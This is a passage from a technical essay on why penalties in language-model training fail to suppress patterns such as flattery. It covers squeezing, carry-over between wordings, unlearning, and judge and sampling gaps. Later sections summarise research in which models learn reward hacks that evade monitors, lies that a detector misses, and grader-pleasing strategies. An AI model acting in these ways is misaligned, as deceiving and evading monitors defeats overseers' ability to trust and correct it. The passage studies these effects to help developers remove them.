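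Squeezing is worst when the penalized output was already unlikely. Suppose the penalized output has a probability of 0.01 and three others have 0.90, 0.05 and 0.04. After one step of size 1, the penalized output drops to about 0.002 and the most likely output rises to about 0.96. The other two fall to about 0.023 and 0.018, less than half of what they had, although they weren't penalized. Most of the top output's gain of almost 0.06 comes from these two, because the penalized output lost less than 0.01.

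Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probability the models assigned to other responses, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses, answers to other questions, and random English sentences.

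Almost all the tracked responses became less likely, eventually including the preferred ones. Probability moved instead to the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than the preferred responses rose during ordinary fine-tuning (from −130 to −90).

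This result supports squeezing, but the rejected response's rephrasings didn't gain the probability it lost. They also became less likely, partly because the penalty changed weights they share with the rejected response, though their probability fell more slowly. The probability went to whatever was already most likely, which isn't necessarily a good response or similar to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland suggest this concentration may be why models trained this way sometimes repeat phrases.

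### When a penalty squeezes less

DPO's usual training pairs make squeezing worse because people or other models often wrote the responses, so the model being trained may assign them low probability. It is more likely to assign high probability to a response it has just generated. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason training on a model's own samples often works better.

They also tried to reduce squeezing by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO. To do this, they fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and rejected responses instead of the preferred ones alone. Its answers were slightly worse at first, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them to the ordinary model's answers 69% of the time, and Claude did 60% of the time.

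Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found less benefit when they tested the same remedy on Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 under ordinary DPO and by 12.2 with extra fine-tuning before DPO. For unrelated responses, it fell by about 28 under ordinary DPO and about 20 with the extra fine-tuning.

Their own method weakens the penalty on a rejected response once that response has become rare. In one version it multiplies the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by

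$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. This weight is close to 1 for a likely response, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.10, and less than 0.01 when $s$ is near zero. With this version or a similar one based on the response's least likely tokens, preferred responses gained slightly more than 1 in log-probability, and unrelated ones lost between 1 and 4. But rejected responses fell by only 7 or 8, compared with 26 under ordinary DPO. For a developer who wants to suppress a behavior, that is a real cost, since protecting the rest of the distribution leaves the unwanted responses more likely than they would otherwise be.

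Pairing a penalty with a reward can also prevent squeezing at a single position. The penalty raises all the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, while an equally strong reward for a preferred token lowers them in the same proportion. Ren shows that these effects cancel if the penalty and reward apply to the same context, so only the preferred and rejected tokens' logits move. Final Token Preference Optimization, the training method from the Antislop paper, meets this condition because its chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text.

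Preferred and rejected responses soon diverge. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the first two tokens of each are predicted from the same context, because both second tokens follow the prompt and "I". From the third token on, the penalty and the reward apply to different contexts. In a small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, Ren trained on random preferred and rejected sequences of equal length. The distributions became more peaked, so the penalty and the reward did not fully cancel.

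Squeezing can also be useful. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same question. They made a single update on one mathematics question at a time and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. For many questions, the correct answers gained several times as much when they switched off the penalties on wrong answers. For some others, the penalties helped, possibly because they squeezed probability into a correct answer that the model already favored. Training one model without penalties lowered its average performance by 1.3%.

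### Unlearning that only changed the wording

In unlearning, the most likely alternative to a penalized answer is often the same answer in other words. Li and colleagues examined this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only learn about them through fine-tuning. The task here is to make the model forget 10% of them and remember the rest.

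One question was which language an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a broad, global audience". After unlearning with NPO, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered, "She mainly writes in English."

This had looked like substantial forgetting on standard measures. The probability score for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The truth ratio, which compares the model's probabilities for correct and incorrect answers, fell from 0.63 to 0.34.

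ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The two answers here share "writes", "in" and "English". The original has 15 words if the author's hyphenated name counts as two, so the score is 3/15, or 0.20. The score gives "English" no more weight than "in", although "English" is the entire secret. Conversely, if the model had repeated the original sentence with "Mandarin" in place of "English", it would have scored 0.93 without revealing the secret.

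Li and colleagues give several more examples from a larger model. When asked for another book by one fictional author, it still gave the correct title, "The Village That Vanished", with a ROUGE-L score of 0.36. When asked where another author's novels are set, it replaced a "South Asian backdrop" with picturesque towns in India and scored 0.08. Gradient ascent also gets a perfect score on these measures, even though the result is useless. The models trained this way answered questions by repeating the word "always", including questions about authors they should have remembered and the location of the Acropolis.

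To see whether such rewordings were common, Li and colleagues generated many answers with the original model and sorted them by probability into a high-likelihood group (the top fifth), a middle group (the next two fifths) and a low group (the rest). An AI judge then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the original answer. The high-likelihood answers were the closest, followed closely by the NPO model's answers and then the middle group. The NPO model's answers were also much closer than those from a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors.

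With both gradient ascent and NPO, the high-likelihood rephrasings at first became more likely as the penalized answers became less likely. Under gradient ascent this didn't last, because the model soon began to produce gibberish. NPO's penalty weakens as the penalized answers become less likely, so the model kept producing coherent text and the high-likelihood rephrasings kept their increased probability.

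The tracking is stronger evidence than the judge's ratings. The judge's published instructions describe a high score as successful unlearning but also define the highest score as "identical meaning", so it is unclear how the judge applied the scale. The tracking doesn't depend on the judge, although it covers likely answers in general, not only those that reveal the fact. The rise during training supports the claim of squeezing. The persistence of a rephrasing doesn't prove it alone, because a rephrasing that was already likely would survive even if its logit never moved.

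### Penalizing the model's own likely answers

Li and colleagues conclude that unlearning should also penalize the answers to which the probability would otherwise move. They call these the model's beliefs, meaning the tokens or whole answers that it currently finds most likely. Their first method, BS-T, works on tokens, and their second, BS-S, on whole sequences. ("BS" stands for bootstrapping.)

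At each position of the original answer, BS-T finds the $k$ most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, which gives a distribution $q$. It then divides the penalty between the original token $y$ and these likely tokens:

$$t = (1 - \lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\,q, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \sum_v t_v \log \pi(v)$$

Here $e_y$ puts all its weight on the original token, and $\lambda$ sets the share of the penalty that goes to the likely tokens. The loss sums over all positions in the answer. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary gradient ascent.

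This formula counteracts squeezing less than it may seem to. Let $M$ be the total probability of the $k$ likely tokens. Gradient ascent raises an alternative token's logit by $\eta\,\pi(v)$, and BS-T multiplies this rise by $1 - \lambda/M$ for the likely tokens. A typical setting was $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. If those ten tokens hold nearly all the probability, the rise in the alternatives' logits and the push against the original token both shrink by about a fifth, so the step is almost a smaller gradient ascent step. This is because penalizing all tokens in proportion to their probabilities has no net effect, as each token's own penalty exactly offsets the lift it gets from the penalties on the others.

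BS-T can do more if the tokens outside the top $k$ have substantial probability, or if $q$ is flatter than the model's own distribution. Li and colleagues include a temperature setting that flattens $q$.

BS-S has the model write several likely answers to each question and adds them to the texts that training penalizes. The developer can collect these answers once at the start or have the model write new ones during training. New answers can include rephrasings, such as "She mainly writes in English", that an early penalty has made more likely. If training penalized fresh samples in proportion to how often the model produces them, the penalties would again roughly cancel out. The extra penalty has an effect when the samples over-represent the most likely answers or come from an earlier version of the model.

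Both methods steadily lowered the probability of the original answers and of the likely alternatives, without the initial rise that occurred under gradient ascent and NPO. When asked again about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the BS-T model said that she writes in "the Taiwanese dialect". The BS-S model no longer mentioned English either, but its answer was partly nonsense and included the phrase "win linguistic language". When asked whether a fictional author's books are available in languages other than English, both models stopped naming the languages but still said that there were many, so they still answered the question correctly.

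Overall benchmark scores rose only slightly. The table compares the methods on three sizes of Llama model, using a score that combines forgetting the chosen authors and preserving everything else. "Retrained" is a model that never saw the forgotten authors. All the unlearning methods also trained the models on material they were supposed to remember.

| Authors to forget | Model size | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
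|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 8B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 3B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 8B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 1B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 3B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 8B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S beat NPO in every row, by 0.01 to 0.07. BS-T often matched NPO or scored slightly higher, and in one case scored lower. When Li and colleagues combined the sampling from BS-S with the NPO loss on the largest model, the score for forgetting 10% of the authors was 0.63, the same as for NPO alone. On a separate multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, NPO reduced accuracy to 27% and BS-S to 26%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. The larger difference was in general knowledge, where the BS-S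 model scored 54% and the NPO model 44%.

These scores may understate the improvement, because they share some weaknesses of the measures Li and colleagues criticize. When the smallest model was trained to forget 10% of the authors, NPO scored 0.58 for forgetting alone, the same as the retrained model. Yet a model trained with NPO in that setting still generated text stating that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English.

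BS-S also needs extra time to generate answers, and its memory use grows with the number of answers per question. With more than five answers, training no longer fit on a single 80 GB GPU. Both methods are sensitive to $\lambda$, which developers may have to tune for each model and dataset.

Neither method checks whether a likely answer reveals the forgotten fact. That may be acceptable in unlearning, where a confident answer about a forgotten author is suspicious anyway. It would be a problem in training away flattery, because a method that penalized the most likely replies without judging them could also penalize honest ones, such as the second most likely reply in the poem example.

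## When a penalty on one wording carries over to others

In the poem example, each reply's logit could change independently. In a real model, a penalty on "What a brilliant plan!" also makes "This plan is inspired" less likely if the two compliments depend on many of the same weights in the same way. This carry-over counteracts the squeezing effect. If it is strong enough, a developer can suppress a whole pattern by penalizing only a few of its wordings.

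### How one training step affects other outputs

Ren splits the influence of a training step into three factors. Suppose a model trains on an input $x_u$ with the output $y_u$, and a researcher wants to know how its predictions change for another input, $x_o$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probabilities of the possible outputs change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

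The last factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the loss residual, which determines how strongly the loss pushes each logit up or down for the training input. In gradient ascent, it lowers the logit of the penalized output and raises the others.

The middle factor is the similarity kernel. It compares how the logits for the two inputs respond to changes in the weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) = \nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^{\top}$$

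If no weight affects both sets of logits, the kernel is zero and the step doesn't change the predictions for $x_o$. In experiments with handwritten digits, Ren found that the kernel stayed fairly stable during training.

The softmax term, $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^{\top}$, subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each logit's change. An output becomes more likely only if the change in its logit is greater than this average.

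In a language model, the input at each position includes the prompt and the response so far, so the full calculation adds up effects across positions. It is simpler to treat each reply to the poem as a single choice again. The kernel then becomes a table of similarities between replies, and one step of gradient ascent against reply $y$ changes the logit of reply $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v = -\eta\,\Big(\mathcal{K}_{vy} - \sum_u \pi(u)\,\mathcal{K}_{vu}\Big)$$

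Penalizing one reply lowers the logit of any reply that is more similar to the penalized one than it is, on average, to the model's replies (including itself). If each reply has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to all others, the formula reduces to the one behind the squeezing effect, in which every logit except the penalized reply's rises.

Now suppose that any two compliments have similarity 0.5, the two honest replies also have similarity 0.5, and a compliment and an honest reply have similarity 0. After one step of size 1 against the first compliment, the logits of the other three compliments fall by about 0.1 instead of rising. The probability of flattery drops from 0.70 to 0.58, compared with 0.61 when all the replies had similarity 0 to each other.

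The effect of this small difference grows with each step. In the version of the example where the most likely alternative was another compliment, eight steps of gradient ascent raised the probability of flattery from 0.75 to 0.90. With the similarities above, it falls to 0.38 after three steps and below 0.01 after eight. The second compliment still starts out more likely than either honest reply, but penalizing the first now makes the second less likely too.

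The compliments have to resemble each other more than they resemble honest replies. If every pair of replies had similarity 0.5, each logit would change half as much as with no similarity, so training would be slower but the probability would end up in the same places.

### How much carry-over suppresses a pattern

Carry-over can also be summarized as a single number. Suppose training lowers the first compliment's logit by 4 and those of the other three compliments by $4k$, and leaves the honest replies alone. The four compliments began with probabilities 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the new probability of flattery is

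$$B' = \frac{0.40\,e^{-4} + 0.30\,e^{-4k}}{0.40\,e^{-4} + 0.30\,e^{-4k} + 0.30}$$

The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column shows what happens if the honest replies' logits also fall by $4k$.

| $k$ | Flattery, honest replies unaffected | Flattery, honest replies also lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 60% |
| 1 | 4% | 70% |

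With no carry-over, flattery ends at 51%, even though the penalty has almost eliminated its most common wording. With $k = 0.5$ it ends at 14%. With $k = 1$ it ends at 4%, as it would if the four compliments were one fixed string. A negative $k$ would mean that the penalty reinforces the other compliments. At $k = -0.25$, flattery would end at 73%, slightly above where it began.

This $k$ is illustrative, not measured. Real carry-over would vary between pairs of wordings and between models, and could change during training. Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments suggest that it is often positive, since rephrasings of a rejected response became less likely along with it. But unrelated responses also became less likely. If a penalty lowers honest replies as much as the other compliments, more carry-over makes the result worse, as the last column of the table shows. At $k = 1$, all six logits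 fall by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change.

### Facts learned from several paraphrases

More wordings do not always make something harder to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) mostly found that facts a model had learned in several wordings were easier to unlearn than facts it had learned in a single sentence.

The models were fine-tuned on facts about invented people, so they could not have seen these facts before. One set of models saw a single description of each fact, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". Another set saw three paraphrases of each fact, such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". One dataset had 862 facts about 100 people, and the models had to forget 100 of those facts. The other dataset used the TOFU questions about fictional authors, and the models had to forget all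 40 facts about two of the 200 authors.

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of unlearning. One was gradient ascent. The other, called a task vector, trains a copy of the model until it overfits the texts to forget, and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in weights from the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

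They ran each method on three kinds of text: the exact sentences from fine-tuning, one new description of each fact, and several new paraphrases. They then tested the models on wordings that had appeared in neither fine-tuning nor unlearning. They scored each fact by the probability the model assigned to the missing information, such as the father's name, when the prompt supplied the rest.

Stronger unlearning also damages facts that the model should keep. To measure this trade-off, Wu and colleagues plotted the retained facts' scores against the target facts' scores as unlearning became stronger, and calculated the area under the curve. Their main metric, Norm-AUC, divides each score by its value before unlearning, while a second metric, AUC, uses the raw scores. A Norm-AUC of 0.5 means that both scores fall at the same rate, and a higher value means that the target facts' scores fall faster.

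The table gives Norm-AUC averaged over the six combinations of method and text. For the last column, the models had learned each fact inside a longer passage that summarized many facts about one person.

| Model and facts | One description | Three paraphrases | Longer passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, invented people | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Llama3-8B, invented people | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
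| Gemma2-2B, invented people | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Llama2-7B, fictional authors | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Across both metrics, learning from paraphrases matched or beat learning from one description in 43 of 48 comparisons in the paper's table, though the count in its text is 44. The gains are modest, at most 0.10 and about 0.03 on average for Norm-AUC, and all five losses are on that metric. On AUC, learning from paraphrases gave the better result every time, but those models also started with more knowledge to retain. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B gave the right answer to an unfamiliar wording an average probability of 0.68 if it had learned from paraphrases, and 0.47 if it had learned from one description.

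That starting difference may explain the result. A model trained on only one sentence can memorize its wording, while a model trained on several paraphrases is more likely to store the fact in a form they all share. A penalty on one wording then also affects the others, which corresponds to a larger $k$. Wu and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so this is an inference from the models' scores.

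Both sets of models had to forget the same facts, but forgetting was slightly easier for the models that had seen those facts in more wordings. This doesn't fit the simple claim that more wordings make a target harder to train away, since the facts can be worded in just as many ways in both cases. Difficulty must also depend partly on how a model has stored the target. A language model sees flattery in a great many wordings during training and may store much of it in a shared form.

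However, the result may not extend to flattery. Every description of Reid Perry's father contains the name Richard Perry, so the penalties repeatedly apply to the same few tokens, but compliments share no such name. The experiment also used only three paraphrases, and it tested only facts the models had learned in fine-tuning, not those from the original training on huge text collections.

Shared storage was a drawback in the longer passages about invented people. Norm-AUC fell to about 0.5, which means unlearning erased the facts to keep about as fast as the facts to forget. The passages about authors scored higher because the models had to forget either everything about an author or nothing. When Wu and colleagues rebuilt the passages about invented people from separate one-fact sentences, Norm-AUC rose by 0.09 to 0.14. In these models, unlearning seems to carry over between facts learned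 together, whether or not a developer wants to remove them all.

### Traits that lie along one direction

Research on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text, provides evidence that different wordings of a behavior can share an internal form. A set of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some traits correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

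Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for such directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and under instructions to avoid it. The trait's persona vector is the average activation in the first case minus the average in the second. Adding the sycophancy vector while the model writes makes its answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes them less so. The method also worked for malice and making up facts.

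They then fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on data that brought out these traits. The further a model's activations moved along a trait's vector, the more of the trait a judge found in its answers, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. To prevent this change, they added the vector during fine-tuning. This supplies the shift that the model would otherwise learn from the data, so training pushes the weights less in that direction. When they stopped adding the vector after training, the models showed less of the trait than models trained without it.

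A vector built from one set of answers therefore changed answers in many other wordings, without a list of phrases. If many compliments depend on the same direction, a training step that weakens it makes all of them less likely, so their kernel similarities are high. But penalizing sampled compliments is less precise than adding a known vector, because the penalty could weaken the shared direction or only teach the model to avoid the sampled wordings. The experiments also don't show that one direction accounts for every form of a trait, and the model might praise the next poem with a kind of compliment that barely depends on it.

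Reward hacking, in which a model cheats on a task to earn a high score, allows a more direct comparison between a penalty and removal. Penalizing the cheating that an automated monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. To avoid this, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose GRAFT, a method that uses no penalty. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only a designated set of parameters, which the developer deletes at the end.

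Deleting those parameters could also prevent hacks that the monitors couldn't detect. At least in these experiments, which used small models and simple monitors, the detected and undetected hacks must have relied on some of the same parameters. But sharing parameters doesn't ensure that a penalty will carry over. During ordinary training, an undetected hack still earns a high reward, which may strengthen that hack more than the penalty on a detected hack weakens it.

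### When the penalty reaches wanted answers

A kernel computed from a model's weights may not match a person's sense of which answers belong together. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a case where this mismatch does harm. DPO often makes the preferred response less likely along with the dispreferred one, an effect they call likelihood displacement.

The effect appeared in about the simplest setting possible. The model reads one statement and replies with a single token to show whether it agrees. After ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, it trains with DPO on one prompt. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point in training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

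| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
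| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The drop in Llama's probability from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless because the probability moved to other spellings of the same answer. The smaller drop for "Sure" is worse because some of its probability moved to "No". Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes", even though "Yes" wasn't in the pair.

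The cause lies partly in how a model turns its internal state into logits. The state is a list of numbers $h$, each token $v$ has its own list $W_v$, called an unembedding, and the logit is their product, $z_v = W_v \cdot h$. If the unembeddings stay fixed, a DPO step on two single-token responses moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the dispreferred one. The logit of any token $v$ therefore changes in proportion to

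$$\Delta z_v \propto W_v \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

If each unembedding were a single number for how negative a token is, "No" might be 1, "Never" 2 and "Yes" −1. The difference between "No" and "Never" would be $1 - 2 = -1$, so the step would lower the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raise that of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" would widen as the loss requires, but the model would mainly have learned to be less negative. Real unembeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the difference between two similar tokens can still point towards one with the opposite meaning.

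For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of a pair with a score they call CHES:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+,\; \sum_j h_j^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^+$ and $h_j^-$ are the model's internal states at position $k$ of the preferred response and position $j$ of the dispreferred response. The first term is large when the sums of these states over the two responses point the same way, and the second corrects for the size of the preferred response's own sum. A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and in the paper's analysis, training on such pairs lowers the preferred response's probability the most.

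When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to responses that complied. Pairing a good refusal with a slightly worse one causes the same problem as pairing "No" with "Never", because penalizing the worse refusal also makes refusals in general less likely. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented the damage, and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred responses.

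Training against flattery carries a similar risk. The same sentence can be flattery about a weak essay and fair praise for a strong one, so penalizing it in the first case may also discourage it in the second. The training data have to show the model how flattery differs from deserved praise, and collecting more compliments to penalize won't do that.

The same kind of training can also make similar wordings more likely. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that in an idealized model a DPO step leaves the probability of any response outside the dataset unchanged. When they trained a real model for one step on a single pair, the probabilities of most other responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. With a larger dataset, many preferred responses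 became less likely, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to interference between related responses. One pair's preferred response can resemble another pair's dispreferred one, so training on the second pair makes the first pair's preferred response less likely.

### Traits that spread without a reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait that nobody rewarded if the trait tends to appear in responses that score well. The rest of training may then strengthen the trait more than an occasional penalty weakens it.

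Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how much of a trait a response shows, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the response's own score doesn't change, the average level of the trait changes by

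$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a trait spreads when the responses that show it gain probability. In the poem example, $s$ is 1 for a compliment and 0 for an honest reply. Removing the first compliment sets its $\omega$ to 0 and that of every other reply to $1/0.6$. The covariance is −0.20, which matches the fall in flattery from 0.70 to 0.50. The covariance sums over every wording, so it includes both carry-over and squeezing.

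To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but each prompt also included someone's suggested option. When the suggestion was right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When it was right 25% of the time or less, suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns no extra reward. In every condition, the equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured change.

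The equation can account for a change only after a training step, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after that step. It can't predict a whole training run. It also doesn't identify which training pressures made a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure those pressures.

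It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model that works out what the grader rewards can use the same reasoning in every task, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that kind. *Physics of RL* supports this with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate, even if it starts out very rare.

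The same logic could help a developer suppress a pattern. Penalizing flattery about poems, business plans and political opinions might weaken whatever those cases share, while penalizing it only for poems might teach the model a rule about poems. But variety helps only if the training penalizes flattery in most of these settings. Otherwise, flattery that pleases the grader is itself a strategy that works across environments.

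Carry-over can also change during training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies student models that pick up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output doesn't mention it. Broad shifts shared by many traits came first, and more specific ones followed. When teachers favored red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, the students' preferences for related colors rose together early on. In one case, the student's preferences for red and scarlet later overtook its preference for vermilion, its teacher's favorite. A value of $k$ measured early in training might therefore be wrong by the end.

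Researchers also can't reliably predict which traits will change together. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, the LessWrong author megasilverfist and others (2026) trained models to show more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all the others. They invited predictions before releasing the results and scored them by rank correlation, where 0 means no information and about 0.85 was the highest achievable score. The best entry scored 0.36 on the trait pairs for which it made predictions. When blanks counted as predictions of no effect, the best score was 0.30, from an entry based on human psychology. A developer who penalizes one trait would therefore have to measure the effect on other traits.

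## Recognizing a pattern and covering its forms

Training has to penalize some wordings of a behavior before the effect can carry over to others. It can penalize a wording only if the model writes it during training and something recognizes it as bad. Both are nearly certain for a common fixed string. But with a pattern such as flattery, the model may not write some wordings during training, and others may go unrecognized.

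### What a judge misses

A text search for "tapestry" makes no mistakes, but a judge of flattery will miss some flattery and flag some honest praise.

Suppose 30% of a model's replies are flattering and the judge catches 90% of them. Out of 100 replies, it catches 27 flattering ones and misses 3. If training eliminates every wording the judge catches and the other replies keep their relative odds, the 3 missed replies remain alongside 70 honest ones. About 4% of the model's replies (3 out of 73) are then still flattering. In general, if a behavior has probability $B$ and the judge catches a share $r$ of it, what remains is

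$$B' = \frac{B(1 - r)}{1 - Br}$$

| Flattery before training | Judge catches 70% | Judge catches 90% | Judge catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 41% | 19% | 2% |
| 95% | 85% | 66% | 16% |

A judge that works well on an occasional habit can fail on a dominant one.

The penalty doesn't push the remaining 4% down, because the judge passes all of those replies. If the developer also uses this judge to measure the result, flattery will seem to have disappeared.

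This calculation assumes that the judge always misses the same wordings. If it missed one compliment in ten at random, training would still penalize each wording nine times out of ten, and all of them would eventually fade. Flattery persists when the judge consistently misses it, as it might with a review that omits a plan's fatal flaw.

Some training methods reinforce these misses. Suppose GRPO compares eight replies: five honest ones, two compliments that the judge catches, and one that it misses. If caught replies score 0 and the others score 1, the average is 0.75. The missed compliment scores above average, so training makes it more likely, along with the honest replies.

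A stricter judge catches more of the unwanted behavior but also flags more innocent replies. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector that reads a model's activations. It caught about 68% of lies when set to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when allowed to flag 1%. If the judge in the flattery example also flagged 5% of honest replies, and training eliminated those too, the remaining flattery would barely change, at 4.3%, but the lost honest replies might include deserved praise.

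### Wordings that training never samples

Even a perfect judge can flag only what the model writes. If a wording appears in a share $p$ of outputs, the probability that it is absent from $n$ independent samples is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a fixed string and a pattern each appear in 10% of outputs, but the pattern is split across 100 wordings at 0.1% each. After 1,000 samples, the string has appeared about 100 times. Each wording has a probability of $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37, of never appearing, so about 37 of the 100 are still unseen. If training eliminates the other 63 but does not generalize to the unseen ones, the pattern still appears in about 3.9% of outputs.

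After 5,000 samples, fewer than one of the 100 wordings would remain unseen on average. If the pattern's 10% were spread evenly over 10,000 wordings, about 9,500 would remain unseen. If one stock compliment instead accounted for half of the pattern's probability, it would appear in training almost immediately, however many rare wordings made up the rest.

The assumption of no carry-over is probably too pessimistic in many cases, although squeezing could also make some of the unseen wordings more likely.

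The judge's errors add to the gaps left by sampling. If the judge flags a wording with probability $r$ each time it appears, the wording goes unpenalized with probability $(1 - pr)^n$. With $r = 0.9$, about 41 of the 100 wordings go unpenalized after 1,000 samples, instead of 37 with a perfect judge. If the judge never recognizes a type of flattery, $r = 0$ and more sampling doesn't help.

### Training towards the judge's mistakes

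The calculations above treat the judge's error rate as fixed, but training can raise it by moving the model towards outputs that the judge wrongly accepts.

Cundy and Gleave tested this with 65,000 examples in which a model could answer a question truthfully or lie. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened, and the system can admit or hide that it recommended unsuitable content to children. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie the detector caught earned −1, and an undetected lie earned 2. The last score represents human raters who prefer the lie because they don't recognize it. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on preferences based on these scores, then used it to train the model with GRPO.

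A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies in the original data lied in 8% of its answers, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. If the second model had picked its lies at random, they would have scored an average of 0.29 points each, less than the truth. Its actual lies scored higher because it learned to tell ones that the detector missed. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so the 8% figure is approximate.

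Mathematics makes it easier to measure how a judge's errors change, because a program can check the answers independently. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. A judge that accepts a wrong solution is like one that misses flattery. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters. Its accuracy on new problems was 33% at the start, and the last column gives its accuracy after 150 training steps.

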